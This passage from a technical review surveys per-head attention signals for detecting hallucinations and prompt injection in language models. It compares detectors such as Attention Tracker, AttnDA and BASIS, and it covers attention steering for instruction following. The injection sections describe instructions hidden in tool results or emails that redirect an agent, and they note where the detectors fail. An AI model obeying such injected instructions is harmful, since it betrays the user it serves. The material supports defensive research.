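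$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{h} w_h\, \overline{\text{LR}}^{(h)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and training sets the constant $b$ and a weight $w_h$ for each head. The classifier can give most heads a weight near zero, or give two heads weights of opposite sign, whereas an average would weight all heads equally.

The training data came from the model's own summaries of 1,000 news articles and answers to 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. The table compares the AUROC of this detector with that of a classifier trained on the residual stream at layer 28.

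| Training task → new task | Text scored | Lookback ratios: same task | Lookback ratios: new task | Residual stream: same task | Residual stream: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | Marked spans | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | Marked spans | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Questions → summaries | Eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.661 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
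| Summaries → questions | Eight-token windows | 0.853 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

The eight-token windows are a more realistic test than the marked spans, which give the detector the boundaries of each suspect passage. Nobody knows those boundaries while a model is generating text. On the windows, the detector worked better with the residual stream within a task. The detector using lookback ratios transferred better to a new task, though its AUROC of 0.66 is still weak.

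Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, retrained the detector with different prompts and found that it transferred less well. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, it scored about 0.52 on two datasets, which is close to chance. Their own detector, which uses only each head's attention mass on the supplied passage, scored 0.72 and 0.66 on the same two datasets with all heads included. This measure also excludes the attention sink at the first token, which may partly explain the higher scores, but they did not test this.

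### Selected heads against an average

The signal is concentrated in a subset of heads, but the remaining heads still improve detection. Chuang and colleagues retrained their classifier on only the heads with the largest weights. When it was trained on question answering and tested on summarization, AUROC on marked spans was 0.712 with ten heads, 0.823 with 50, 0.828 with 100 and 0.853 with all 1,024. In the opposite direction, AUROC was 0.792 with ten heads and 0.820 with all of them.

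Later studies disagree about how concentrated the signal is in a few heads. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports that a small subset of heads in Llama-3.1-70B carries most of the information in the lookback ratios, and that the detector performs as well with only those heads. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), about 5% of heads dominated a similar classifier. Only 5% to 10% of heads exceeded 80% accuracy on their own, but in a Mistral model the vast majority performed well alone. Matys and colleagues usually got the best results with about half of the heads or more. They used test scores to identify the best selection methods, so the advantage over using all heads is probably overstated.

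Chuang and colleagues found that heads with positive and negative weights were both useful. When transferred from questions to summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign scored 0.828, while the 100 most positive scored 0.754 and the 100 most negative 0.744. The researchers did not test a single average of all the ratios. Such an average would lose part of the signal if some heads look back more during supported claims and others look back less. But a negative weight doesn't prove that a head looks back less during supported claims, because a classifier can also use one head to correct for another that behaves similarly. Matys and colleagues compared heads one at a time and found that, for most models and datasets, attention to the passage was generally higher in supported text, a difference that an average would retain.

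Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, directly compared selected heads with an average over heads. They measured how strongly each generated token attends to the one just before it. In some heads, this attention drops when the model makes a factual error. From each layer, they selected the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token, which requires no labelled errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected head's attention clearly differed between right and wrong answers, while averaging over all heads in the layer hid most of the difference.

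They also added head selection to an older attention-based detector, which improved it modestly. They scored each detector by how much average answer quality improves after discarding the answers it rates most suspect, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Selecting heads raised the mean score over 12 datasets from 0.101 to 0.144, with improvements on nine of them. Their full method reached 0.413, but it also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens, so most of its advantage comes from something other than head selection.

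Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, then replaced the selected head in the full method with the average over its layer. On all their datasets combined, the average did slightly better in five of six models, by less than 0.01 AUROC. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 0.801 and the selected head 0.794. However, a standard measure based only on token probabilities already scored 0.758 on that model, which left little room for the choice of heads to matter.

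Passages that contradict themselves are a better test, because token probabilities were useless on them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability measure scored 0.504, the average over heads 0.696 and the selected head 0.709. When Hajji and colleagues measured attention to the prompt instead of the preceding token, the average scored 0.703 and the selected head 0.722. Selecting heads helped only a little here. The average and the selected head were both computed with the layers kept separate, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single average over the whole model would lose.

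### Copying heads as detectors

Wu and colleagues noticed that retrieval heads attend mainly to the first tokens of the prompt when a model invents an answer. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern and built a detector that often uses copying heads (*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*).

One method treats an attention weight of $w$ between two tokens as a distance of $1-w$. For each head, it connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, using the smallest possible total distance. Suppose the first answer token gives a prompt token a weight of 0.7, and the second gives 0.2 to a prompt token and 0.6 to the first answer token. The shortest connections have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the average is 0.35 per answer token. In some heads, this average was consistently higher for unsupported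 answers.

Bazarova and colleagues used labelled answers to select at most ten heads per model. The same three heads in Llama-2-7B, and the same four in Mistral-7B, separated supported from unsupported answers on all three datasets they compared. Many of the heads selected most often were among the 25 strongest copying heads, so the researchers tried a version that instead used the four strongest copying heads and required no labelled hallucinations.

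| Model | Task | Heads chosen with labels | Four copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Conversational questions | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | Long answers | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | Conversational questions | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | Long answers | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Copying heads were almost as good as the chosen heads in Llama but clearly worse in Mistral. This is the best evidence that heads known for retrieval can also be used to detect when retrieval has failed. It doesn't show that they work better than an average over all heads, because Bazarova and colleagues didn't apply the same distance measure to all of them.

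### Attention sinks as a signal

Attention sinks can also help detect hallucinations. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) extends the sink score from the first token to every token by averaging the attention weight each token receives from later ones. Its detector, SinkProbe, gives the few highest scores in each head to a linear classifier. The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt, and the lower a token ranked, the more often it was in the model's answer.

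In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, though its lead over lookback ratios was typically only about 0.01. Five of the seven datasets tested general knowledge or mathematics rather than faithfulness to a passage, so attention patterns seem to help detect several kinds of error. A version trained to use as few features as possible performed comparably with only 1% to 4% of them.

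Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the useful sinks are those with large value norms, unlike the usual sink at the first token. Their evidence is indirect. In the middle layers, the features that mattered most to the classifier coincided with larger differences in the length of the attention output between hallucinated and correct answers. Some other layers did not follow this pattern, and the researchers say the pattern does not establish a causal link.

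### Using a detector on another model

A weight learned for head 13 in layer 30 of one model has no obvious meaning in another. To transfer a detector between models, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and the 13-billion-parameter version on the same text and fitted a linear map between their heads. On question answering, the detector trained on the smaller model then scored 0.806 on the larger one, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained directly on the larger model.

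Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, showed that head positions correspond poorly between model families. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Given data about a restaurant that closes on Mondays, both models wrongly wrote that it opened from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in the two models had a correlation of only 0.04. The average correlation across 104 words that both models had hallucinated was 0.07.

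LEMON avoids the problem by ignoring the order of heads within a layer. Its most accurate version for detecting hallucinations applies the same learned operation to each head separately, then combines the results. This preserves information that a plain average loses. For instance, attention masses of 0.30 and 0.05 have the same average as two masses of 0.175, but squaring the masses first gives different averages, 0.046 and 0.031. LEMON learns a more complex operation from the attention between all pairs of tokens, and also uses token probabilities.

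Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on each of six models after training it on the other five. The table shows the average AUROC on tasks where the model had to rely on supplied text.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads between models | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
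| LEMON with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback ratios were barely better than chance on an unseen model, and matching heads recovered only part of the lost performance. LEMON did much better without using information about which head was which. Much of its advantage came from processing token probabilities well, and adding attention raised the score by about 0.05. On ten other models, LEMON scored 0.677 and token probabilities scored 0.538, but those models answered from memory, so that larger gap doesn't measure faithfulness to a context.

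### A head can predict behaviour without causing it

None of these detectors requires the selected heads to cause the error. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed that a feature of a model can predict its behavior without causing it. They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. A string such as "))((" satisfies only the first rule, so the researchers used such strings to test which rule each model had learned.

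Some models had heads whose attention tracked the places where a closing bracket came too early. Models whose heads did this on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. To test whether the heads caused this, the researchers forced all heads to attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Models with the other type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted its use.

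In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted whether a model would apply the correct grammatical rule to new sentences, but removing their attention pattern had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. A head can therefore help predict errors even if masking it has no effect.

Masking results can also depend on the test data. In the bracket models, forcing attention to be uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings.

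These experiments predicted differences between models, but a constraint detector has to predict which prompts a single model will fail on. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also acknowledge that individual heads may be less informative in larger models. The result is a reason not to reject a predictive head for lacking a causal effect, but it is not evidence that any head predicts constraint failures.

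### Unsupported claims and broken constraints

The methods are easy to adapt to instruction following. A researcher could measure each head's attention mass on the constraint instead of on a passage, train a classifier on all the heads, and compare it with their average. The trained detectors probably won't carry over, because an answer can break a constraint while staying faithful to the context. If a customer service model ignores "do not mention the price" and copies the correct price from a manual, its copying heads have worked well, and a hallucination detector should rate the reply as safe.

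A broken word limit resembles a hallucination even less. Every sentence of a 230-word summary may be accurate, and no single claim causes it to exceed a 200-word limit. Detectors that score eight-token windows are designed to find local errors, but a word limit applies to the whole reply. A ban on commas suits this method better, since each violation occurs at one token. But the model obeys the ban by leaving commas out, so there may be no point in the reply where obeying requires strong attention to the ban.

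Chuang and colleagues provide a small indication of this difference. They generated eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one their detector rated most faithful. On multi-turn conversations, this raised the faithfulness score from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10 but left the general quality score at 5.10. The evidence is weak because general quality covers much more than obeying instructions, but it doesn't suggest that choosing faithful text also improves compliance.

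Two other results relate more closely to constraints. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe an earlier detector, SAT probe, which links factual errors to low attention to the parts of a question that restrict the answer. These restrictions determine which facts are correct rather than how the model should write. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also used LEMON to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would make a model produce harmful content. On unseen models, it scored 0.650, compared with 0.585 for attention to the instructions averaged over all heads. LEMON was trained on labelled examples and the average was not, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from separating the heads.

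Training a constraint detector also requires enough examples. Chuang and colleagues needed one to two thousand annotated answers. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a classifier with 1,024 heads as features could fit them perfectly without learning anything general. Testing it on constraint types absent from its training data would show whether it had learned to recognize ignored instructions or only which types fail most often.

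## Can per-head attention detect an instruction that has been overridden?

An ignored instruction is easier to study when the prompt contains the text that the model followed instead. This happens in prompt injection, where the data a model is processing contains an instruction and the model obeys it instead of the user's. In the price example, one of the old emails might contain a request addressed to the model, and the model might carry it out instead of writing the reply. Researchers know which tokens hold the user's instruction and which hold the data, so they can measure every head's attention to each.

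Most detectors predict only whether a prompt contains an injection. Models often continue with the user's task despite an injection, so even a perfect detector of this kind can't show whether the injection overrode the user's instructions.

### The focus score

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) measured attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. In some heads, this token attended much less to the user's instruction when the data contained a prompt injection.

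Their paper uses each head's attention mass on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code divides this by the mass on the instruction and the data together, which gives the focus score:

$$\text{FS}_h = \frac{A_h(\text{instruction})}{A_h(\text{instruction}) + A_h(\text{data})}$$

If a head gives 0.92 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.06 to the instruction and 0.02 to the data, its focus score is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. The division excludes the attention sink from the score, but it also hides how little attention the head may give to the instruction and data combined.

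To select heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 sentences and made a second version of each by adding a simple injection. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction differed clearly between the two versions:

$$(\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\, s_{\text{clean}}) - (\mu_{\text{injected}} + k\, s_{\text{injected}}) > 0$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $s$ is a standard deviation and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head's mean score is 0.80 on clean sentences and 0.40 on injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. The left side is $0.68 - 0.60 = 0.08$, so the rule keeps the head. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the left side would be $-0.08$ and the rule would drop it.

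The detector averages the selected heads' scores and flags prompts with a low average. On two sets of mostly short prompts, it reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

### A few heads against the average over all heads

Hung and colleagues also varied $k$ in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives a direct comparison between selected heads and the average over all heads. They used prompts from the public deepset dataset. The head counts below are approximate.

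| Selection | Share of heads | Number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Averaging over about three selected heads detects injections much better than averaging over all 1,024. A single head does worse than three, so averaging helps when all the averaged heads carry the signal. Hung and colleagues selected the heads on separate data, which is fairer than picking the best heads on the test set. The dataset is small, with 116 test prompts, but the result doesn't depend on the exact number of heads, $k$, since 3 and 4 work equally well.

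The comparison still concerns whether an injection is present, not whether the model obeyed it. Hung and colleagues found that the types of injection that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction, summed over all heads. This hints that attention is related to obedience, but it compares types of injection, so it doesn't show that attention can distinguish successful injections from failed ones on individual prompts.

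### Agents that read long tool results

Hung and colleagues reported that the important heads stay the same across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and prompt injections appear in tool results. With heads selected on synthetic sentences, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.53 in Llama-3-8B, 0.39 in Qwen2-1.5B, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.59 in Mistral-7B. Only Gemma-2-9B did much better than chance, at 0.83. The same detector averaged 0.97 on deepset.

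Selecting the heads on AgentDojo itself raised the average only from 0.57 to 0.62, so the choice of data was not the only problem. Attention Tracker gives each selected head the same weight and discards the rest. Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, uses every head and weights it by how well it separates the two classes. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the weight is:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{injected}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{s^2_{\text{injected}} + s^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

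If a head's mean focus score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under injection and the two variances sum to 0.04, its weight is -10. If another head's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and its variances sum to 0.01, its weight is +10. Attention Tracker could never select the second head, because its score rises.

The table shows AUROC averaged over five models. InjecAgent tests agents that use tools, and LLMail-Inject contains emails sent to a simulated assistant. The last two columns average the results from training on each of the other three datasets.

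| Test dataset | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset | Attention Tracker, other datasets | AttnDA, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| InjecAgent | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

On AgentDojo, weighting every head works much better than using a few equally weighted heads, but only when the training examples also come from AgentDojo. On other datasets, a few equally weighted heads work as well or better when the training and test examples come from the same dataset. Both methods transferred to new datasets better than a classifier trained on the residual stream, which averaged only 0.58. Chuang and colleagues found a similar advantage when they applied a hallucination detector to a new task.

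The samples are small. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases, and InjecAgent provided 992 injected cases but only 16 harmless ones, so a single harmless case can change the AUROC by 0.06 or more. Within AgentDojo, the 95% confidence interval for AttnDA runs from 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. When AttnDA was trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other datasets, the intervals included Attention Tracker's results, so AttnDA's advantage there could be due to chance. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from training on so few cases.

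### Opposing heads and correlated heads

In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo case contained an injection. Such heads held 27.1% of the total squared weight in AttnDA on AgentDojo, 1.3% on deepset and none on LLMail-Inject. Averaging over all heads would partly cancel these opposing changes, as with the heads described earlier that suppress or copy a forbidden word. About a quarter of the heads' signs were unstable when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data, so the overall mixture is more reliable than the role of any one head.

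*Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned attention gates to models and reports a related split between heads. Most shift away from untrusted text, but a minority shift towards it and seem to help the model detect injections.

AttnDA treats each head separately, but heads often change together. Kawasaki and Lee tested whether modeling their correlations as well works better in Qwen2-1.5B after training on AgentDojo.

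| Information used besides the difference in means | AUROC on AgentDojo | Average AUROC on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.601 |
| Each head's variance (AttnDA) | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| Correlations within each layer | 0.983 | 0.382 |
| Correlations between all heads | 0.917 | 0.621 |

Modelling correlations between heads helped on AgentDojo and usually hurt elsewhere. The model has 336 heads, so AttnDA estimates 336 variances, while the version with all correlations estimates 56,616 variances and covariances from fewer than 51 cases. If two heads almost always rise and fall together in the training data, that version can give them large weights of opposite sign, which magnifies any small difference between them. On other data, the two heads may differ for reasons unrelated to injection, and the weights then magnify noise.

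The detector did worse than guessing on the other datasets when it used correlations within each layer. But the version with all correlations scored 0.940 on deepset, better than AttnDA's 0.811. Kawasaki and Lee ran this comparison on only one model and one training set.

### Injections that succeeded and injections that failed

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) sorted injections by whether the model followed them. They gave 2,000 prompts each to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Each prompt had a trusted task before untrusted text containing an injection. Another language model judged whether each reply materially followed the injection. By this standard, 800 injections succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

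Gupta and Tembey selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma by applying Attention Tracker's rule to synthetic sentences, without using information about which injections succeeded. They then measured how well the heads' average focus score separated each group of injections from the same 1,000 harmless prompts, written in the same template.

They tested four other detectors in the same way. PIShield is a classifier trained to recognize injections from the residual stream at the last token. The exposure probe is a similar classifier trained on agents' tool results. The role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a system message. J-lens translates internal states into words, and a classifier uses words such as "fake" and "injection" to detect injections.

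| Detector | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful injections in both models and one of the weaker detectors of failed ones. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognize and reject, whereas an injection that succeeds must draw the model's attention to the untrusted text.

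The average focus scores fit this explanation. In Qwen, the selected heads had an average score of about 0.19 when the injection succeeded and 0.53 when it failed. In Gemma, the averages were 0.23 and 0.48.

How Gupta and Tembey built their test set could have exaggerated the difference between successful and failed injections. They replaced some failed injections with altered versions that succeeded. The alterations added text to the untrusted part, which could by itself lower the focus score. These versions make up 41% of the successful injections against Gemma but only 7% of those against Qwen. The difference is about the same in both models, so the replacements probably don't explain most of it. Successful and failed injections may still differ in wording, length and source.

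### Predicting which injections will succeed

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, compared successful and failed injections with each other, which tests whether attention predicts the outcome more directly than comparing each group with harmless prompts. They tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarization and questions about a passage.

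For each model and task, they calculated every head's focus score at the prompt's last token and trained two linear classifiers on these scores. The presence classifier predicts whether the prompt contains an injection. The outcome classifier, trained only on prompts with injections, predicts whether the model will obey the injection.

The presence classifier detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which injections would succeed, the AUROC fell to 0.707. The outcome classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.953. Attention to the instruction therefore contains information about the outcome, but a detector has to learn it from examples of successful and failed injections.

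The outcome information also seems to involve more heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence classifier used about 10 of the 1,152 heads, while the outcome classifier used 100 to 300. This is partly because Qin and colleagues penalized the outcome classifier much less for using many heads. But a stronger penalty gradually lowered its AUROC, which suggests that the additional heads helped. Positive and negative weights were about equally common, so a plain average across heads might lose much of the signal.

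In one example from Mistral-Nemo, presence heads were mostly in early layers and outcome heads mostly in middle and late layers. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar separation in Qwen3-4B. A detector could identify an attack in early layers, but interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied.

The wording of the trusted instruction could also explain part of the outcome classifier's success. Qin and colleagues wrote each instruction in six versions, from a bare request to one with repeated reminders, and trained the classifier on all six together. When Qwen3-32B summarized articles, 499 of 500 injections succeeded against the weakest version and 31 of 500 against the strongest. A detector could rank most of these cases correctly just by recognizing which version was used.

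Qin and colleagues report the counts needed to calculate how well such a detector would perform. The table compares the detector with the outcome classifier in Qwen3-32B, assuming that the test set contains the six versions in equal numbers.

| Task | AUROC from the instruction's version alone | AUROC from the outcome classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| Translation | 0.77 | 0.851 |
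| Summarization | 0.95 | 0.986 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.76 | 0.930 |

Predicting from the version alone would give an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the classifier. Differences between versions may therefore account for much of the 0.953 average across all models.

Results within a single version show that attention adds more than this. When Qwen3-8B classified sentiment with the bare request, 178 of 500 injections succeeded. The two classifiers together flagged 170 of those and 40 of the 322 that failed. The results were weaker for translation in Qwen3-32B. With a version that repeated the task after the data, the classifiers flagged 145 of 187 successful injections and 117 of 313 failed ones.

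### From injections to ordinary constraints

These two studies come closest to showing that attention in particular heads tracks an ignored instruction. In both, each prompt contained a trusted instruction in a known place, and the researchers checked whether the model acted against it and measured attention before the answer began. The studies of constraint attention averaged it over heads and did not test individual heads, and the hallucination studies did not measure whether a model obeyed.

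However, most broken constraints have no injected instruction competing with them. A model can exceed a word limit, for example, without any injected request for a longer reply. Its heads may then have no competing text to attend to, so the focus score might not fall.

The failures also occur at different points in the reply. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a successful injection made the model output a fixed phrase instead of its answer, so the first few tokens largely determined the outcome. A model can break a ban on commas much later, so attention at the last prompt token may contain little information about that failure.

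Neither study tested whether selected heads predict success better than an average over all heads. The only direct comparison, by Hung and colleagues, was on detecting whether an injection was present, which turned out to be a different and easier problem.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested cases closer to ordinary constraints. In part of its benchmark, the system prompt contained constraints and some user messages contradicted them. Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of the contradictions, depending on the application. It raised false alarms on at most 2% of the other messages, so its threshold may have been too strict for these prompts. A trained classifier that used every head's attention from the user's message to the system prompt made almost no errors.

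Jia and colleagues then tested the classifier on IHEval, a benchmark they had not trained it on, whose system prompts often contain a single constraint, such as a ban on commas. In Qwen3-8B, a version that first averaged each head's attention over all pairs of tokens missed 14% of the conflicts, compared with 4% for a version that processed each pair before averaging. Averaging over tokens can therefore lose information even when the heads stay separate.

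But the labels record whether the two messages conflict, not which one the model obeyed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they follow the system instruction in a conflict, so even perfect conflict detection may be little help in predicting whether a constraint will fail.

### Practical limits on reading attention

Long data can dilute attention and lower the focus score, so a detector with a threshold set on short prompts might flag harmless long ones. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the score of their selected heads only slightly. However, AgentDojo's prompts were much longer than deepset's, and in Llama-3-8B the scores of harmless and injected cases largely overlapped. Tests of a constraint detector should therefore compare prompts of similar length or show that the detector does better than length alone.

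Gupta and Tembey used one template for all their prompts. This removes another source of error, because changing how a prompt marks its parts also changes attention. But their results don't show whether the same heads would work with another template.

Heads selected on one kind of data may also be the wrong heads for another. Kawasaki and Lee calculated the cosine similarity between the weights that AttnDA learned on different datasets. Weights learned on AgentDojo had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with weights from any other dataset, compared with 0.80 between resampled versions of AgentDojo. A researcher who selects heads on short bans may need to select them again for word limits or long system prompts.

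Small programming errors can also distort the result. Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker's original code could add a second start marker to the prompt, which shifted every later token by one position relative to the measured spans. The shift matters little for a long document, but for a five-token constraint it would replace one of the five tokens with an unrelated one.

Some newer models have attention weights in only a few layers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has full attention in every fourth layer, which leaves ten layers that Attention Tracker can use. The other layers can also move information between positions, but they don't produce attention weights that researchers can read, so low attention to a constraint in the ten full-attention layers is weaker evidence that the model missed it.

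Even in ordinary transformers, the software that runs models efficiently usually doesn't return attention weights, because it calculates each head's output without storing the full table of weights between tokens. Researchers have to switch to a slower method that stores it. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token prompt, while reading the residual stream needed only 2.2 gigabytes. Because memory was limited, they used only two of AgentDojo's task areas, which left them with 51 cases.

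The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, so storing it the same way for a 20,000-token prompt, like the one in the price example, would take about 750 gigabytes. Most of this storage is unnecessary because these detectors use only the last token's attention weights, and Kawasaki and Lee suggest software that stores just that row. A constraint monitor could do the same for each new token, since the model calculates one row per head at every step of its reply.

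## Does raising attention to an instruction make the model follow it?

A detector only records attention. To test whether attention to an instruction affects what a model writes, researchers can use attention steering, which changes the attention weights during a run, and check whether the model complies more often. Hsieh and colleagues' positional calibration did something similar for documents, and FocalLoRA trained focal heads to attend more to system prompts. The three methods below need no training, only someone to mark which tokens contain the instruction. One steers selected heads, and the other two steer every head.

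### Three rules on the same weights

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA. In each selected head, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This has the same effect as multiplying the instruction's weights by 100 before rescaling.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, a method that sets a target, usually 0.1, for the share of each head's attention that goes to the instruction. If a head's share is below the target, SpotLight multiplies the head's attention weights on the instruction by the target divided by the current share. Otherwise it leaves the head's weights unchanged.

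InstABoost adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's attention scores in every head, which multiplies the corresponding attention weights by $e^B$ before rescaling. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, tried multipliers up to 20.

All three rules therefore have the same form. If the instruction's mass is $s$ and the rule multiplies its weights by $m$, the new mass is:

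$$s' = \frac{m s}{1 + (m-1)s}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.05 to the instruction and 0.35 to everything else. With a multiplier of 5 for InstABoost, the weights become:

| | First token | Instruction | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| PASTA, if it selected this head | 0.101 | 0.840 | 0.059 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 0.571 | 0.095 | 0.333 |
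| InstABoost, multiplier 5 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.292 |

SpotLight ends slightly below its target because rescaling shrinks all the weights again. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new mass always lies between target / (1 + target), which is 0.091 here, and the target.

Every rule also takes weight away from the first token, which is usually an attention sink. In this example, PASTA cuts the sink's share of attention from 0.60 to 0.10, so a nearly inactive head could output a vector with a much larger norm. Some of the effect of steering may come from activating such heads.

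The rules differ most in which heads they change. The next table shows the attention mass on the instruction after steering, for three heads that start with different amounts.

| Mass before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.840 | 0.095 | 0.208 |
| 0.30 | 0.977 | 0.300 | 0.682 |

SpotLight makes heads that normally ignore the instruction read it, and doesn't touch heads that already read it. InstABoost does nearly the opposite.

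### PASTA: steering selected heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues selected heads by steering each one on its own, measuring the model's performance on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, and ranking the heads separately for each task. They kept the heads that ranked near the top for all four tasks. In LLaMA-7B, 53 heads were in the top 400 for every task. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 of the model's 1,024 heads would be expected to meet that standard, so some heads are useful across tasks, but most of each top 400 is specific to its task.

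In one task, the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation in JSON. The table shows how often the reply was valid JSON, and how often it also gave the right occupation.

| Method | LLaMA-7B: valid | LLaMA-7B: valid and right | GPT-J: valid | GPT-J: valid and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 84.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 72.7 |
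| PASTA, heads selected on the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| PASTA, heads selected on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 91.5 | 18.6 |

Attention to the instruction clearly affects whether these models follow it, but a poor choice of heads can make a model follow the format and neglect the input text. In the last result, GPT-J almost always wrote valid JSON but usually gave the wrong occupation, and it was less accurate than with no steering. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues selected GPT-J's heads on the JSON task alone, 85.7% of replies were valid JSON and 79.4% also gave the right occupation.

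Steering every head with PASTA's rule reduced LLaMA-7B's format accuracy below the 60% it achieved with a plain prompt. Steering more of the selected heads improved compliance up to a point, then reduced accuracy and fluency. The researchers recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

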